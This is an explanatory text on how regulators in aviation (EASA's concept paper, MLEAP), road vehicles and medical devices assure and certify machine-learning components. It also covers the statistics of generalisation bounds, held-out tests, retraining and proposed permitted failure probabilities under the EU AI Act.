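EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, began with two studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera systems for pilots. The first, published in 2020, examined a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The second, *CoDANN II* (2021), examined a network that detects other aircraft. It also covered unfamiliar inputs, the assurance level a network should have, and how conventional tracking software uses the network's output. EASA then wrote a concept paper to tell applicants what to expect before binding rules exist. It published Issue 02, the version most later work cites, in March 2024.

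The concept paper adapts the V-shaped process of conventional development, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests, checking each level against the requirements for that level. For a learned component, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. The engineers write the component's requirements and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, and show that the data are correct, complete and representative of that domain.
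3. Before training, they fix the type of network, the training method, the performance they expect and the limits they will accept for robustness and stability.
4. They train networks and choose one by its validation results.
5. They check the chosen network on the test set.
6. They convert it into a program for the aircraft's own computer and check it again there, because rounding or shrinking the weights can change its behaviour.

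Many of the detailed objectives address weaknesses that researchers had already measured. Applicants must analyse how much the result of training depends on factors such as the random starting weights, the problem D'Amour and colleagues found in their 50 image networks. They must test the network in snow and fog, on inputs from outside its domain, and on adversarial examples. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if the network fails on the original one and they go back to improve it.

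For safety-related applications, the test set should have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. This rule is weaker than it looks, because a test set containing near-copies of training data, such as successive video frames of the same approach, would satisfy it. EASA expects stricter independence for more critical applications, but leaves the applicant to write the requirement.

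Structural evidence has a smaller role. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around single inputs. EASA also accepts that it may be impossible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The applicant must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

### Generalisation bounds as an objective

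The applicant should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" (Objective LM-04) and "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" (Objective LM-14).

As an example of such a bound, EASA gives one that uses the VC dimension *d*. With *n* training examples and probability 1 − δ, the gap between the training error and the error in operation is less than

√((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

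One of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights. Even if its VC dimension were no larger than that, the applicant would need about 1.6 billion training examples to reduce the gap to one percentage point. Most networks that interpret images are far bigger. Citing the first Daedalean study, EASA acknowledges that for large models the bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

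For now, EASA accepts error bounds that the applicant obtains from an ordinary held-out test, even for an objective that seems to call for learning theory. These bounds don't depend on the network's size, but they require a large test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 held-out examples are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one.

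This makes LM-14 largely redundant. It is useful for checking a theoretical bound, because the test set then supplies separate evidence. If the bound came from the test set, verifying it on the same examples is circular, and the applicant would need a second test set.

Neither objective sets a maximum for the bound. A bound of 40 per cent would satisfy the wording of LM-04, but it would be unlikely to pass the safety assessment, where the test results are judged against the needs of the function. EASA leaves the applicant to define and justify acceptable levels for each use.

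Christensen and colleagues describe a much stricter demand, writing that EASA's guidelines require correct output across the entire input space, which their stored corrections provide for a table of encounters. But EASA defines learning assurance as showing that a component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", which can be below 100 per cent. Where a table exists, matching it exactly goes beyond that objective.

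### What the MLEAP project found

EASA left several of these methods to a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on the project, trying out ways to meet the harder objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues published the results in *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024. They worked on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with networks.

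The results on data are the most sobering. Galibert and colleagues count more than fifteen factors that determine whether a dataset is complete and representative, and the project looked for methods to measure them. No method or tool it tried could isolate even some of these factors. They all gave "fuzzy" information that an expert had to interpret, and none gave helpful results on speech. Galibert and colleagues still found most of the methods useful for organising an assessment. They recommend using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance, then using the trained network's behaviour to find what is missing.

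This finding affects more than the data objectives. An applicant can calculate a limit on the error rate exactly, but experts must still judge whether it applies to the aircraft's actual flights.

Galibert and colleagues reviewed and classified the known bounds on generalisation, and they list misunderstanding these bounds among the common mistakes in practice. Some measures based on the size of the weights even correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who used one to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that does worse on new data.

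The project's targets, a word error rate of 10 per cent for the transcripts and 95 per cent accuracy for damage detection, also show how far such tasks are from the most critical aircraft functions. Tools with this accuracy can help a person who checks the results, but they could not be relied on without that check.

### Which systems EASA will accept

EASA rates a system on two scales, its level of authority and its assurance level. At authority Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it acts with remote monitoring or none. The assurance level comes from conventional aviation and depends on the worst effect of a failure. The table shows the usual limits for large aeroplanes, and the hours follow from the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence.

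| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Learned components accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | None |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | None |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Trained on labelled data |
| D | Minor | No fixed limit | – | Also trained on unlabelled data |

EASA attributes the cut-off to a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For networks trained on unlabelled data, it names generalisation bounds as one of the difficulties. The cut-off happens to fall about where testing alone becomes infeasible. A hundred copies running continuously would complete 300,000 hours in about four months, but 30 million hours would take 34 years. For conventional software, authorities rely on the development process required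 at each level instead of such a test, but no agreed process exists yet for learned components at levels A and B.

EASA also restricts designs with a guard. In conventional systems, engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level than its function would otherwise need if an independent component protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component. This seems to remove the main practical benefit of the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, at least where the function as a whole is at level A or B. EASA says it will revisit the limitation when it has more experience.

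Christensen and colleagues cite research projects within the permitted range, which show that conventional development assurance can cope with some learned components up to level C, including one that recognises runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, thought an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. There is no public sign that this has happened, and EASA's overview of its AI work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 mentions no certified system.

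### From guidance to rules

The concept paper isn't binding. EASA proposed the first rules on 10 November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, which covers Level 1 and 2 systems. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, the rules build on Issue 02 and will eventually change 17 sets of aviation regulations. The proposal is also EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through aviation's own regulations.

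Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in an aviation training magazine, reports that, according to EASA, the proposal deliberately limits how critical a learned system can be at first. The proposal also forbids learning in operation, so developers may retrain a network only offline and must introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further and told the magazine that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most networks that interpret images, however well they did in tests.

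The consultation closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The comment period for Issue 03 ended in August.

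Applicants are also waiting for an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been writing for years. It is meant to give European and American manufacturers a common process for developing and approving learned components. In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming". Until it exists, each applicant has to negotiate with the authority over what evidence is needed for each project.

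The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It separates learned AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses and build on existing safety methods. It has no list of objectives comparable to EASA's. But Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, so the two authorities' requirements may end up fairly similar. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes both authorities as still developing their guidance and stresses that high accuracy alone will not be enough.

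EASA (2026) gave the September conference a list of questions that an authority could ask an applicant. The questions cover how the developers chose and labelled the data, whether the tests included abnormal and extreme conditions, and how anyone would notice if performance got worse in service. EASA also warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The list does not specify a permitted failure rate.

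### Road vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and nobody approves a car before it goes on sale. The national regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. Road users therefore largely bear the risk from untested situations until there is evidence of a defect. In Europe, and in many other countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, manufacturers need approval for each type of vehicle before they can sell it.

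The main documents for learned components and automated driving differ in how much they fix in advance:

| Document | What the manufacturer has to show | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Risk is acceptable even when nothing is broken, for example when a working detector misses a pedestrian | The manufacturer sets a target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A safety argument for the AI component, including how its data were specified and checked | None |
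| UL 4600 (first issued in 2020) | A complete safety case for an independent assessor, with indicators to monitor in service | None |
| UN Regulation 157 (in force since 2021) | Automated lane keeping causes no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | A model of a careful driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |

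The first three are voluntary standards. ISO 21448 is the closest to the statistical arguments in this field. It sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous, and the manufacturer has to make the dangerous ones rare. The manufacturer can list and test the known situations. For unknown ones, it usually derives a target from accident statistics, such as a distance to drive without a serious event, which leads to the large mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated. UL 4600, whose main author was Philip Koopman, concentrates on the quality of the argument and leaves the manufacturer to choose and defend any numerical targets.

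UN Regulation 157 models a careful driver with a formula. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the modelled driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. This gives a clear pass or fail for every cut-in that testers can stage, but it assumes that the system has detected the other car and sets no limit on how often a network may fail to do so.

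The European regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour only as an example, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. The figure is still the nearest thing to an official failure rate for driverless vehicles. At 30 miles an hour, it is about a quarter to a third of the American rate of fatal crashes. By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to support the figure with 95 per cent confidence, which is over three times as long as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. No test before approval confirms the figure, which serves as a target for the manufacturer's argument. The authority therefore has to rely on the safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, simulations and a limited number of track and road tests.

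### Medical devices

Authorities give test sets the most weight in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Its guidance recommends testing on patients whose data were not used in development, ideally from other hospitals, and reporting the results with confidence intervals. It also recommends separate results by characteristics such as sex, age, ethnic group and make of scanner. These would reveal a weakness like Questar's uncertain performance with another recorder, if the sample includes enough patients from each group.

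The FDA sets no general performance threshold. The company proposes targets for its device, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks or, for most devices, whether the new one is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. For example, IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye damage without a doctor interpreting the image. Before its trial, the developers set targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent among 900 people at ten clinics, and the FDA authorised the device that year.

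The device therefore misses about one in eight patients who have the disease, and the 95 per cent interval for sensitivity ran from 82 to 91 per cent. No aviation authority would accept such an error rate for an important function. But eye damage from diabetes usually develops slowly, patients should come back for regular tests, and many would otherwise have had no examination at all. The authorisation covered only one camera model, a sensible limit given what D'Amour and colleagues found when they tried similar networks on an unfamiliar camera type.

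As in aviation, the manufacturer has to prove its case before selling, but the FDA can accept considerable statistical uncertainty if the alternative is worse. The uncertainty is greater for patients in small groups, because a trial seldom includes enough of them to establish a useful statistical limit.

### One set of weights at a time

Evidence from a held-out test applies to one set of weights, and retraining can change all of them. Even if developers add only a few hundred images to correct a single weakness, in principle they have to make the whole statistical case again.

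A company that updates its network every month needs a new test each time. If the limit is one error in a thousand, each test requires about 3,000 new labelled examples without an error. The chance of passing a bad version also grows with the number of versions tested. Suppose the company tries 20 versions, each with a true error rate just at the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the company has to test each version on about 6,000 examples without an error.

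EASA will not accept a system that can learn in operation, and it asks for evidence that even shrinking or converting a trained network has not harmed its behaviour. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates, and to check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved.

The FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance, under a provision Congress passed in 2022. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the device, what results a new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original device, the company can release versions that follow it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as a new use for the device, needs the FDA's agreement again.

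The plan reduces paperwork, but statistical evidence about the old weights still doesn't apply to the new ones. Each version has to pass its own test, and the result is sound only if the plan prevents the company from tuning successive versions to the same test set. The company also takes on more of the responsibility for noticing a bad update, because it judges its own results between the FDA's reviews.

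### A permitted failure probability

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but doesn't say what level is appropriate. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act gives buyers no figure to compare it with. Levy and Perl (April 2026) regard this omission as the central gap in AI regulation, and note that legal scholars have also criticised the Act for letting most providers certify themselves.

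Levy and Perl propose two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, within which the system must meet it. Then the developer runs a statistical test and gets a certificate only if the upper limit on the failure rate is no higher than δ. They compare the first decision to setting a speed limit, which society accepts although it knows that some people who obey it will die. They argue that engineers can't derive such a number, so someone accountable should choose it in public.

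The authority could also divide δ into a budget. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl consider glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weight the failure probability in each condition by how often it occurs:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a camera meets glare in 2 per cent of hours, has scratches in 1 per cent and always has noise. The authority could allow a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these rates add up to 10⁻⁹. Developers would then know which condition to work on. But the budget covers only the listed conditions, so it omits cases such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

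Levy and Perl take their limit of 10⁻⁹ from aviation, but their certificate does not include the design review that makes people willing to believe that number. The certificate relies on RoMA, which fits a bell curve to a network's confidence scores, and neither this curve nor any feasible number of images can support such a low limit. Aviation also does not work in the way they suggest. Its engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software the authority checks that the developers followed a process of the required rigour.

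The scores may also not follow a bell curve, as the method requires. One remedy Levy and Perl suggest is to redefine the disturbances until the scores do, for instance by replacing random typing errors with substitutions of similar words. They would mark whatever falls outside the new definition as uncertified. Even so, the test's requirements would then determine what the certificate covers. Users would still make typing errors, and an authority would learn little about those from a certificate for something else.

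Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen ε could certify compliance with a flawed measure, that the certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, and that industry has not adopted the tools. They also think a certified failure rate might become a benchmark in court. That could help an injured person if the system fails more often than certified. But if the certificate is wrong, it could protect the manufacturer, and the victim would have to prove that the statistics were faulty.

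They reply to such doubts that somebody always sets a tolerable failure rate. If the authority doesn't, the developer does so by deciding when to stop testing, and nobody else can question the choice. Others can contest a published number, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test and show that a certificate was wrong. Process documents contain no claim that a test could refute. This is a good argument for the first stage, and it doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could fix δ and accept an exact limit from a held-out test, a proof, or the record of a guard, whichever suits the system.

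The authority then has to set a limit that the evidence can support, like Sizewell B's limit of one failure in a thousand demands. With a δ of 10⁻⁹ for a pedestrian detector, it would have to either refuse every product or accept an extrapolation that no test can check. The authority would also need separate limits for particular groups of users.

Levy and Perl are right that Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, but they say the same of every major jurisdiction. The European regulation on automated vehicles already suggests a figure, and the FDA has accepted devices judged against targets set before the trial. Levy and Perl's example, a car's braking system, falls largely outside Article 15 because the AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, though future versions of those laws must take the Act's requirements into account.

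The postponement of the Act's deadlines leaves more time to set numerical thresholds for the systems it covers directly. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that most duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Unless the technical standards still in preparation supply thresholds, providers will decide for themselves what level of accuracy is appropriate.
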